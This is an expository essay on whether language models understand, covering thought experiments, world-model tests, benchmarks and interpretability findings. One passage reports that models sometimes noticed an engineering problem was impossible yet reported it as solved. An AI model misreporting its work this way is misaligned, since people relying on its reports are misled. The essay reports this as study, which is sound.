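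Harnad proposed a solution in which a system would first form internal copies of what its senses receive, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina. From these it would learn to pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything else, and attach the name "horse" to them. Once it had grounded enough names this way, it could learn others from descriptions, just as someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is. Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), stress how much this differs from Searle's position. Harnad's problem affected only symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols, and he expected neural networks to help solve it, whereas Searle meant his argument to apply to networks as well.

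Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020) applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers want to get across. They define understanding as working out the intent from the expression. They claim that a system trained only on form, the text itself, cannot learn this relation.

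They illustrate the claim with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It does well with small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said on similar occasions. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

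In a paper the next year, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch pieces of language together according to probability, without reference to meaning. The phrase became the usual shorthand for the sceptical view.

Unlike Searle's room and Block's machine, the octopus fails. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. This refutes the expectation that systems trained mainly on text would have no sensible answer, but not necessarily the principle behind it, since the scenarios are, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, "illustrative, not diagnostic". It is also unclear whether the principle applies to current models, because Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning from text paired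 with images, or from computer code that includes tests listing the right output for a given input.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) reviews the replies to the sceptics. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text is a good place to learn those relations for abstract concepts such as justice or prime numbers, which nobody can touch. The argument works less well for "coconut", because most people would expect someone who knows the meaning to recognise a coconut.

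Mandelkern and Linzen argue instead that speakers can refer to a thing without having had contact with it. People who never met the mathematician Peano can refer to him because their community has passed down his name. A model trained on the community's writing might be able to refer to him in the same way. But reference gained this way doesn't amount to much understanding. A schoolchild can refer to quarks after hearing the word once. Søgaard points out that a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same connection to its training text as a more capable model.

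Training on images and actions is a more direct answer. A model that has learned from photographs can pick out the coconut, which the octopus could not do. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets a response from the computer to its use of the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but add that the response reaches the model mostly as text and changes its weights only if developers later train on the record. Harnad's problem seems solvable this way. Searle would not be persuaded, because he thinks a camera only delivers more symbols.

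### Five positions on meaning

Søgaard finds five positions in the literature and sorts them by distinguishing inferential from referential semantics. Inferential semantics concerns how expressions relate to one another. Someone who knows that buying a car means buying a vehicle has some grasp of it. Referential semantics connects expressions to things in the world.

| Position | Do models grasp relations between expressions? | Do their words refer to things? | Some of those he assigns to it |
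|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, they have only syntax | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because their internal arrangement of concepts matches the world's | Pavlick |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, because they belong to a chain of language users | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots that have learned from human feedback | Mollo and Millière |

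Søgaard thinks the first position amounts to the second. Models draw far too many correct inferences about new sentences to have memorised them all, so he suspects that the sceptics are really denying that the models' words refer to anything. That may be true of Bender and Koller, who grant that a system might learn semantic relations between words from text alone, but it is doubtful for Searle, who would say that the man in the room could carry out the inferences too.

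Søgaard argues against the fifth position by supposing that a model is already so good at conversation that feedback training changes none of its weights. The model would be identical before and after training, yet the fifth position implies that its words refer to anything only afterward. He calls this absurd. But a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, because of where it came from, and someone who thinks reference depends on history can likewise accept that the words of two identical models differ in whether they refer.

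He holds a sixth position, that models have both sorts of semantics and that reference depends partly on their internal structure and partly on outside connections. Colour words may get their reference mainly from structure, and personal names mainly from the chain of speakers. This position seems the most reasonable of the six, since the arguments for the third and fourth concern different kinds of words and are compatible. But all six are about meaning, and someone could accept the sixth and still deny that models understand, on the grounds that models have no experience.

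### A chatbot that passes every test

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagined a chatbot called Z to bring out this last disagreement. Z runs on ordinary hardware and only performs mathematical operations. Anyone may inspect its code, weights and training data. It excels on every existing test of language and every test anyone will ever invent, but supposedly has no subjective experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether Z understands.

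They offer a definition for each answer. A system *functionally* understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert, and *consciously* understands it if it also has subjective experience. Z functionally understands everything it does, and a chess engine functionally understands chess. Neither has conscious understanding, assuming that the engine, like Z, has no subjective experience.

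Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest that anyone who denies that Z understands must be treating consciousness as a requirement, because nothing else distinguishes a zombie from a human being. That is true of the zombies in philosophy, which are physically identical to people but have no experience. Z only behaves as well as people do, and it also differs from them in its body, its history and perhaps the way it processes information. If Z processed information in the wrong way, Block could deny that it understands without mentioning consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z couldn't be a lookup table, since a finite memory can't hold the infinitely many texts that a language allows. But Block had pointed out that every test a person could take is finite too. To isolate the role of consciousness, the thought experiment has to stipulate that Z also processes information as people do when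 they understand something.

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that very little would be missing with that added. He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley holds that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need only the access kind, which current models can reproduce. He says people assume otherwise because they picture the mind as a theatre with an inner observer who has to watch every thought. He doesn't claim that models have experiences.

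Everyday cases support Masley. A reader understands this sentence without any experience of working out its grammar. Someone in a dreamless sleep still understands arithmetic, which would be impossible if understanding were a kind of experience.

The other side's view is harder to define than Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest. They cite the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would have to write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". But Jefferson was describing what a machine would need to do to equal a brain, which is a higher standard than understanding a sentence. They also cite Searle, who wrote in 2010 that the Chinese room had shown that a program is not sufficient for consciousness. Searle's original paper mentions consciousness only in passing and doesn't rely on it in the argument.

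Searle's answer to the case of the sleeper, as Nonzero reports his later view, is that an unconscious state can be about something only if it could become conscious. The sleeper's knowledge of arithmetic meets this condition, and Z's does not. This answer needs a reason why the potential to become conscious should matter. It makes no difference to explaining the tides. But if Z has never felt pain, it plausibly lacks part of what there is to understand about pain, as with grief. So phenomenal consciousness seems necessary for understanding some things but not for understanding in general, which is close to Masley's "mostly".

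Some people deny that Z is possible. They believe that consciousness plays an essential role in understanding, so nothing could perform like Z without it. If they are right, excellent performance would be evidence of consciousness as well as understanding.

### Which objections better performance could answer

We can ask anyone who denies that a model understands to name a task it will fail as a result. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if programs that had seen only separate texts in two languages learned to translate as accurately as programs trained on translations. Alternatively, they added, accurate translation might not require understanding. Søgaard takes the first view. He argues that programs can already match up the words of two languages by comparing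 what models have learned from each separately, which would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax. Sceptics can always reply that a task doesn't require understanding, but if they do so each time a model succeeds, they are no longer making a prediction.

New abilities, such as recognising a horse in a photograph or finding a cup in a kitchen, can settle Harnad's problem, but higher scores on text alone cannot. A success counts for more against Block's objection when the tester knows how large the system is and what it could have memorised.

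Searle and those who require consciousness cannot name a task that a model would fail for lack of understanding. Searle stipulates that the man in the room answers as well as a native speaker, and the chatbot Z passes every test by definition. No performance could therefore answer their objection, but they also have no grounds for expecting a model to fail at anything. Masley complains that people who say AI can't really think often go on to conclude that it will never discover anything new, which neither the Chinese room nor Z supports.

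## Tests of whether accurate prediction brings understanding

Thórisson's group regarded prediction as the crudest evidence of understanding. But language models learn mainly by predicting text, and many AI researchers expect that a network that predicts text well enough will learn about whatever the text describes.

Those who think accurate prediction brings understanding argue that what people write depends on things outside the text. The next move in a chess record depends on where the pieces are, and the total on a bill depends on the prices above it. A network can memorise common openings and common bills, but most positions and bills are new to it, so it can only keep improving by tracking the pieces and adding up the prices. A network that predicted perfectly would have to track everything that affects what comes next.

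### What the training loss rewards

The reasoning is sound for a perfect predictor, as the training loss shows. Suppose that after some context the text continues with token *x* in a fraction *P*(*x*) of cases, and that the network gives *x* the probability *Q*(*x*). Each time *x* comes next, the loss is −ln *Q*(*x*), so the average loss in that context, summing over all tokens, is

−Σ *P*(*x*) ln *Q*(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*x*) ln *P*(*x*) + Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)]

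The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the network. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. Because ln *z* ≤ *z* − 1, with equality only when *z* = 1, this term is never negative and is zero only if *Q* equals *P* for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives the true probabilities.

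Suppose the next word is "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time. A network that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives "left" 50%, the loss is 0.69. If it gives "left" 90%, the loss is 0.76, because each "right" then adds a large loss.

The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a network at the minimum gives the true probability to every sentence that could follow. It would respond differently to any two contexts that tend to continue differently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues similarly prove that, for games and other systems with fixed rules, a model that gets the legal next moves exactly right in every situation also gets every legal sequence of moves right.

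However, the true probabilities are those of the training text. If most people who write about a subject repeat a myth, a model that predicts their text as well as possible will repeat it too. The loss also doesn't constrain the model's predictions in contexts that never occur in training.

Real networks only come close to the minimum loss, and because the loss is an average, a network can come very close while missing differences that seldom affect the next token. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh ignores the discs already in the grid. Yet a column can have 1,001 heights and is full at only one of them, so in more than 99% of positions every column is open and any move the program picks is legal.

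### A walk along five squares

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler system. A counter starts on square 1 of a row of five. At each step it makes a random legal move, which can be left (L), right (R) or staying in place (S). L is illegal on square 1 and R on square 5. The network is given only the letters and has to predict the next one. Such a system is called a deterministic finite automaton. It has a limited number of states, here the squares, and each legal letter leads from the current state to exactly one next state, which may be the same square.

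The histories RRL and RS both end on square 2, so the same sequences of moves are legal after both, and a network that has learned the squares should treat them alike. The histories R and RR end on squares 2 and 3, so the network should distinguish them. Checking only the next move doesn't show whether it does, because all three moves are legal on both squares. The squares differ only in which longer sequences are legal. LL is legal from square 3, but from square 2 the second L would take the counter off the row. RRR is legal from square 2 but not from square 3.

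The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence, possibly a long one, is legal from one state but not the other. Vafa and colleagues based two tests on it. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model finds the sequences that are legal after only one of two histories that lead to different states.

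A model has to do well on both the compression and distinction tests. A program that allows the same moves after every history would get a perfect score for compression, but it would find none of the differences that the distinction test measures. The usual test only checks whether the network's top prediction is legal. A program that always predicts S would score 100%, because staying is always legal. The training loss is a stricter test. In a long walk along five squares, the lowest possible average loss is 0.97, and a program that ignores the counter's position cannot do better than 1.09. But on a row of 100 squares, the counter is rarely at an end, so the gap shrinks to about 0.005 and the same kind of program can come within half a percent of the best possible loss.

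### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the two tests to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took pick-up and drop-off points from records of taxi rides and generated routes between them on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training data did not include the map itself. Some networks learned from the shortest routes and others from random walks. The largest had 1.5 billion weights.

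The networks gave very good directions. When the researchers asked for routes between pairs of places that were not in the training data, the network trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route 97% of the time. The researchers then added detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal turns and letting it continue from there.

| Measure | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
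|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: share of real differences found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with a 50% chance | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes with a 75% chance | 0% | 74% |

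The training sequences for shortest routes averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects roughly a third of rides, which is also roughly the share that failed. A single unexpected turn therefore seems to have been enough to ruin most of the affected rides. We would say that a driver who failed this way had learned routes but didn't know the streets. The network had been trained only on shortest routes, and the loss didn't reward it for handling detours.

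The network trained on random routes did much better. But for about half of the states in the compression test, it still treated two routes that had reached the same place, and had the same destination, as if they allowed different continuations.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of this network's routes. Their procedure added a street that doesn't exist only when a route could not otherwise fit. The map still contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate and drew a map from those. It looked much more like Manhattan. So the network's mistakes were not just random errors in following an accurate map.

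The networks did contain information about where the car was. A simple program could read the current intersection from their internal numbers more than 90% of the time. But the networks did not use this information consistently, like the student who has Newton's law encoded in his brain but keeps misapplying it.

### Orbits without gravitation

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and also covers tides and falling objects. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn a law like Newton's.

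They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that repeats a planet's last position. The researchers then tested what the network had learned by giving it a few examples of a new task, predicting the force between a star and a planet. Newton's law gives this force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. A network that already used Newton's mechanics should learn this task quickly. But after further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

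In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found the correct law every time when the researchers ran it on a simple method that had the true masses and positions.

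That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the simple method was given the masses and distances, while the network had to work them out. An orbit also reveals almost nothing about a planet's mass, because light and heavy planets follow nearly the same path around a star. To compensate, the researchers included two true force values from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another nonsensical formula. The network resembles Kelvin's tide machine, which reproduced the tides accurately without representing gravity.

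Vafa and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure on the row of five squares. They labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, trained the networks on 100 labelled histories and tested how they labelled new ones. One score measured how far a network treated histories that end on the same square alike, and a second measured how well it separated histories that end on different squares. A perfect network would score 1 on both. A transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top predictions of the next move were always legal. The LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The networks were more likely to confuse squares that had the same legal moves, such as 2 and 3.

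Networks trained on the board game Othello made similar mistakes. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, the board it produced often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The network had learned as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. This was still a lot, since a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves could afterwards be trained to judge which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch.

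### How far design and data explain the failures

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The network therefore started training with no information about which positions were close together, and it learned the geometry only roughly. Points on a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, a network is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

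Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also used simpler data, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could see. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Newton's law suggests why. For a short time step Δ*t*, the planet's next position is approximately

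***r***(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2***r***(*t*) − ***r***(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM****r***(*t*)Δ*t*²/*r*³

where ***r*** is the planet's position relative to the star, *r* its distance and *M* the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star. Two positions are enough, provided that the network can work out the pull.

This result shows that transformers trained on prediction can learn Newton's mechanics. But it also supports the main point of the earlier study, because a network that predicts orbits accurately could be either Keplerian or Newtonian. The researchers obtained the Newtonian network by restricting the network's input, and they knew in advance which restriction suited the law. The Keplerian network also learned something true about orbits, though it doesn't help with forces.

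A broader reply to both of Vafa's studies is that the networks were small and their training data narrow. The taxi networks were trained only on compass directions, whereas a language model's training text includes guidebooks, court records and complaints about closed streets in Manhattan. The studies' results give this reply some support. The network trained on random routes handled detours far better than the one trained on shortest routes. Of two Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested in 2024, the one trained on artificially generated games passed both the compression and the distinction tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Variety in the training data seems to have mattered more than quality, and language models train on very varied text.

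Still, large language models have failed tests of this kind. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" implies the same seating as "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3", so a solver should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction.

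In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, the positions of a planet and the force on it at ten of them, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor. Multiplying each value by the square of the distance would have given nearly the same number each time. All three models could surely have stated the law of gravitation if asked, so they failed to recognize that it applied. But the test was small, with five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced these three and GPT-4.

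*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (October 2026) tested newer models on pairs of engineering problems, one solvable and one impossible. As in a distinction test in ordinary language, the two problems in each pair are similar but call for different responses. Models sometimes noticed that a problem was impossible and reported it as solved anyway. From the final report alone, such a model would seem to have missed a contradiction that it had found. This failure is serious for anyone who relies on the report, but it is more a failure of reporting than of understanding.

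The same test shows that a single run can miss large differences in consistency between models. On the first run, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol were close enough that their margins of error overlapped. But in one group of 25 solvable problems, Astra solved every problem in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers at Google built a benchmark around this kind of consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown some coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four, and according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the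 Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of families. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

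Part of the drop follows from simple arithmetic. Faisal gives Astra's score on single tries as 97.8%. If its errors were spread evenly and at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 70% of the time. It did much better than that, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, and it is very dependable on the rest.

People might not do well by this standard either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If errors were random, someone with that score would pass only about a fifth of families, though people's errors probably cluster too. The choice of questions also favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once and, according to Faisal, at least three of four human raters got it right. The results therefore show that models have weak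 spots, but not how often they fail at easy questions in general.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. They included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Only 316 of the 544 questions include an image, so models got these wrong about twice as often as text-only questions, or more.

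A model that misreads the colour of a letter may still understand colours, letters and the question, as a short-sighted person can. Errors about paths and positions are harder to classify. The model may have failed to see where a line goes, or it may have seen the line and reasoned badly about space. Researchers can test this by describing the same picture in words and asking again. If the model then answers correctly, the problem was probably in its vision.

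The score for families also combines two different kinds of evidence, from repeats and from variants. Suppose one model gets 15 of the 16 answers right, and another gets 12 right because it fails all four attempts at a variant in which only the objects have changed. Both fail the family. The single error is mainly evidence about reliability, like a miscalculation by someone who knows how to add. The four errors on one variant suggest that the model's method depends on something irrelevant to the question, which is evidence that it has not understood the question in general. The taxi study's comparison with randomly corrupted routes separates the same two possibilities, and the errors there pointed to a faulty map.

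An unreliable model can be useless in practice because, as Rojas points out, small error rates add up over a task with many steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete a 23-step task only about half the time. These failures wouldn't by themselves show that the model lacks understanding, just as we wouldn't conclude that a tired pilot doesn't understand a harbour because she runs aground once in 23 trips.

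A system can be consistently wrong, so consistency doesn't prove understanding either. In matters of opinion, consistency may not even be desirable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared nine models with people on differently worded versions of questions about values. People gave the same answer across versions about 85% of the time, and eight models did so 100% of the time. The ninth, Scout, repeated its answers to the same question about 93% of the time, but contradicted itself on about 21% of personality questions that came in opposing pairs. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on many published psychology experiments, likewise found that the models' judgments were more confident and less varied than people's.

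A network at the minimum of the training loss would vary its answers as much as the people who wrote its training text. Current models vary less, probably because developers further train them to give correct and helpful answers. The argument from perfect prediction therefore doesn't exactly describe these models, even as an ideal. When a question has one right answer, varying less than people do can be an improvement, because the most accurate prediction of what people write includes their mistakes.

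## Whether models can explain, judged from inside and from what they say

The visitor with the tide table could predict high water but could not explain it. To explain something, a system must hold the principle that connects the facts and state it accurately. People can do either without the other. A cyclist keeps her balance by a method she cannot describe, and a student can recite Newton's law of gravitation without being able to use it.

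A language model, too, can have one of these abilities without the other, and researchers test them differently. They test whether a model holds a principle by looking inside the network to work out which computations produce its answers, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They test whether the model can state the principle by asking it and comparing what it writes with what it does.

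### From concepts to principles

Philosophers often describe understanding as seeing connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to what researchers have found inside networks and distinguish three tiers of understanding. *Conceptual* understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects things with one another, as in the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. *Principled* understanding connects many facts through a rule they all follow.

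The evidence for conceptual understanding consists of features, which are directions in the space of a network's vectors that correspond to something in the input, such as fur or sarcasm. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active in response to the phrase "the colored bridge in SF", descriptions in several languages and photographs, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was involved. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

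This last experiment shows that the feature affects what the model writes and doesn't merely coincide with mentions of the bridge. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the feature doesn't reach such values on its own.

A network can store a fixed fact in its weights, as when they link the feature for the bridge to a feature for San Francisco. A game is harder because the facts keep changing. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a given square.

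In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small network on such lists alone. They left out every game with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still made legal moves in those games. They then trained probes, which are small programs that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. The best probes had an error rate of 1.7%, but they were complicated, which left room to doubt that the network represented the board in a form it could use. Neel Nanda and colleagues addressed this doubt by looking for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. Probes that compute only a weighted sum could then read the whole board almost perfectly.

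Both teams also changed the board inside the network by altering the numbers that stood for a disc. The network then made moves that were legal only on the altered board. Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to many games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. If we found seeds on the crow's perch laid out like the board, and moving a seed changed its next call, we could hardly say that the crow was only repeating sounds.

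However, the network doesn't always rely on its internal representation of the board. Towards the end of a game it seems to use simpler rules of thumb, and Vafa's group found that Othello networks can get pieces wrong while still identifying the legal moves.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours. On it, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 56 comes after 55. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

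During the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorised them. It soon answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low for thousands of passes. After about 10,000 passes, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. AI researchers call such a late jump "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding.

The network's final method has four steps.

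1. It turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the number of times the circle goes round as *a* runs from 0 to 113.
2. It adds the two angles by using the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns back by the angle of *c*. This gives cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which equals 1 if *c* is right and less than 1 if it is wrong.
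4. It does all this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

The circle makes a separate step to subtract 113 unnecessary, because a rotation past the top of the clock lands on the right number anyway. Using five values of *k* widens the gap between the correct answer's score and its neighbours' scores. With only *k* = 1, the correct answer 13 would score 1 and its neighbours 12 and 14 would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the answer. If all five values count equally, 13 scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

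Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others cut its loss by 70%. They also tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the jump was less sudden than it appeared. The general method took shape between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the results on new pairs barely changed. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours a compact method over thousands of memorised answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, this penalty removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network never made the jump.

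This is a very clear case of a network moving from memorised facts to the rule behind them. Unlike the pulleys of Kelvin's tide machine, the network's circles have the structure of what they represent, because adding 113 brings both back to where they started. But the network has only the rule. It cannot apply the rule to a story about clocks or say what the rule is, so it would fail most of Hills's tests for understanding why.

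### One adder for numbers and months

The network in that study was tiny and did nothing else, so researchers have looked for similar methods in real language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from 2024. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses this method instead of moving six places round a circle, even though it represents the months in a circle.

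The researchers showed this by moving internal numbers from one question to another. When they put the model's internal result for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they put the internal result from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the sum came out as 14. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their part of the layer, help the model add numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

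These neurons also work with circles, but the circles match decimal arithmetic instead of the calendar. Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, gives the example of 17 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents 17 as 1 on a circle of two, 2 on a circle of five and 7 on a circle of ten, which are the remainders when 17 is divided by 2, 5 and 10. The researchers had to scale these circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers, and Goodfire accepts that its account is incomplete.

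*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that the model gets every question about months right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 36.3% overall when sums go up to 96. Feucht and colleagues found that in 63% of their interventions on questions the model had answered wrongly, it had computed the right sum. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it added 10 and 20 to get 30 but failed to turn 30 into June. A tester who saw only the wrong month might conclude that the model couldn't add.

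The model represents the months as a circle but doesn't calculate with it, so a tester who saw only the circle might make the opposite mistake and credit the model with clock arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found that it cannot do explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24. It has part of the principle, a general method of addition that it applies to very different subjects, but it can't reliably return to the start of a cycle when a sum passes the end.

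### Many methods at once

Beckmann and Queloz add a caveat to all three tiers. A language model has room for a great many methods and usually runs several in parallel. Some are general, some are crude rules of thumb and some are memorised text. Beckmann and Queloz compare the model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another.

Researchers can partly separate a model's recall from its reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed weights that matter only for a few specific inputs, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory but largely kept its ability to reason logically.

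A model can also contain a good method and still answer using a worse one. Researchers have found a circuit, a group of components that carry out one computation together, that checks whether an argument is logically valid. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as the premise that all apples are "vegetations", because other components react to the content and outweigh the circuit's output.

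People are prone to the same error. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice their shortcuts and override them, and look for a few principles that explain as much as possible. That describes scientists at their best more accurately than it describes most people most of the time. Whether or not people do better, a correct answer doesn't reveal which of a model's methods produced it, so it is a poor guide to whether the next answer will be correct.

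Models can also show a preference for few principles in what they write. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three models observations from an imaginary world in which force equals mass times velocity, so things move only while something pushes them. The models had to infer the law and state it as an organised theory, and they succeeded in 6 of 15 trials. Gemini fell back on the real law, force equals mass times acceleration, in four of its five trials. GPT-5.5 inferred the right rules every time, but in three trials it wrote them as a redundant list without a single organising principle. Claude did best, with three successes, and failed twice at formulating the law. Fifteen trials are too few to rank the models, but they show that a model can get the rules right and still miss what unifies them. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms,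 it has the facts but has not taken the step to a principle.

### Right definitions and wrong examples

A model can also state a principle correctly and then fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this failure after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

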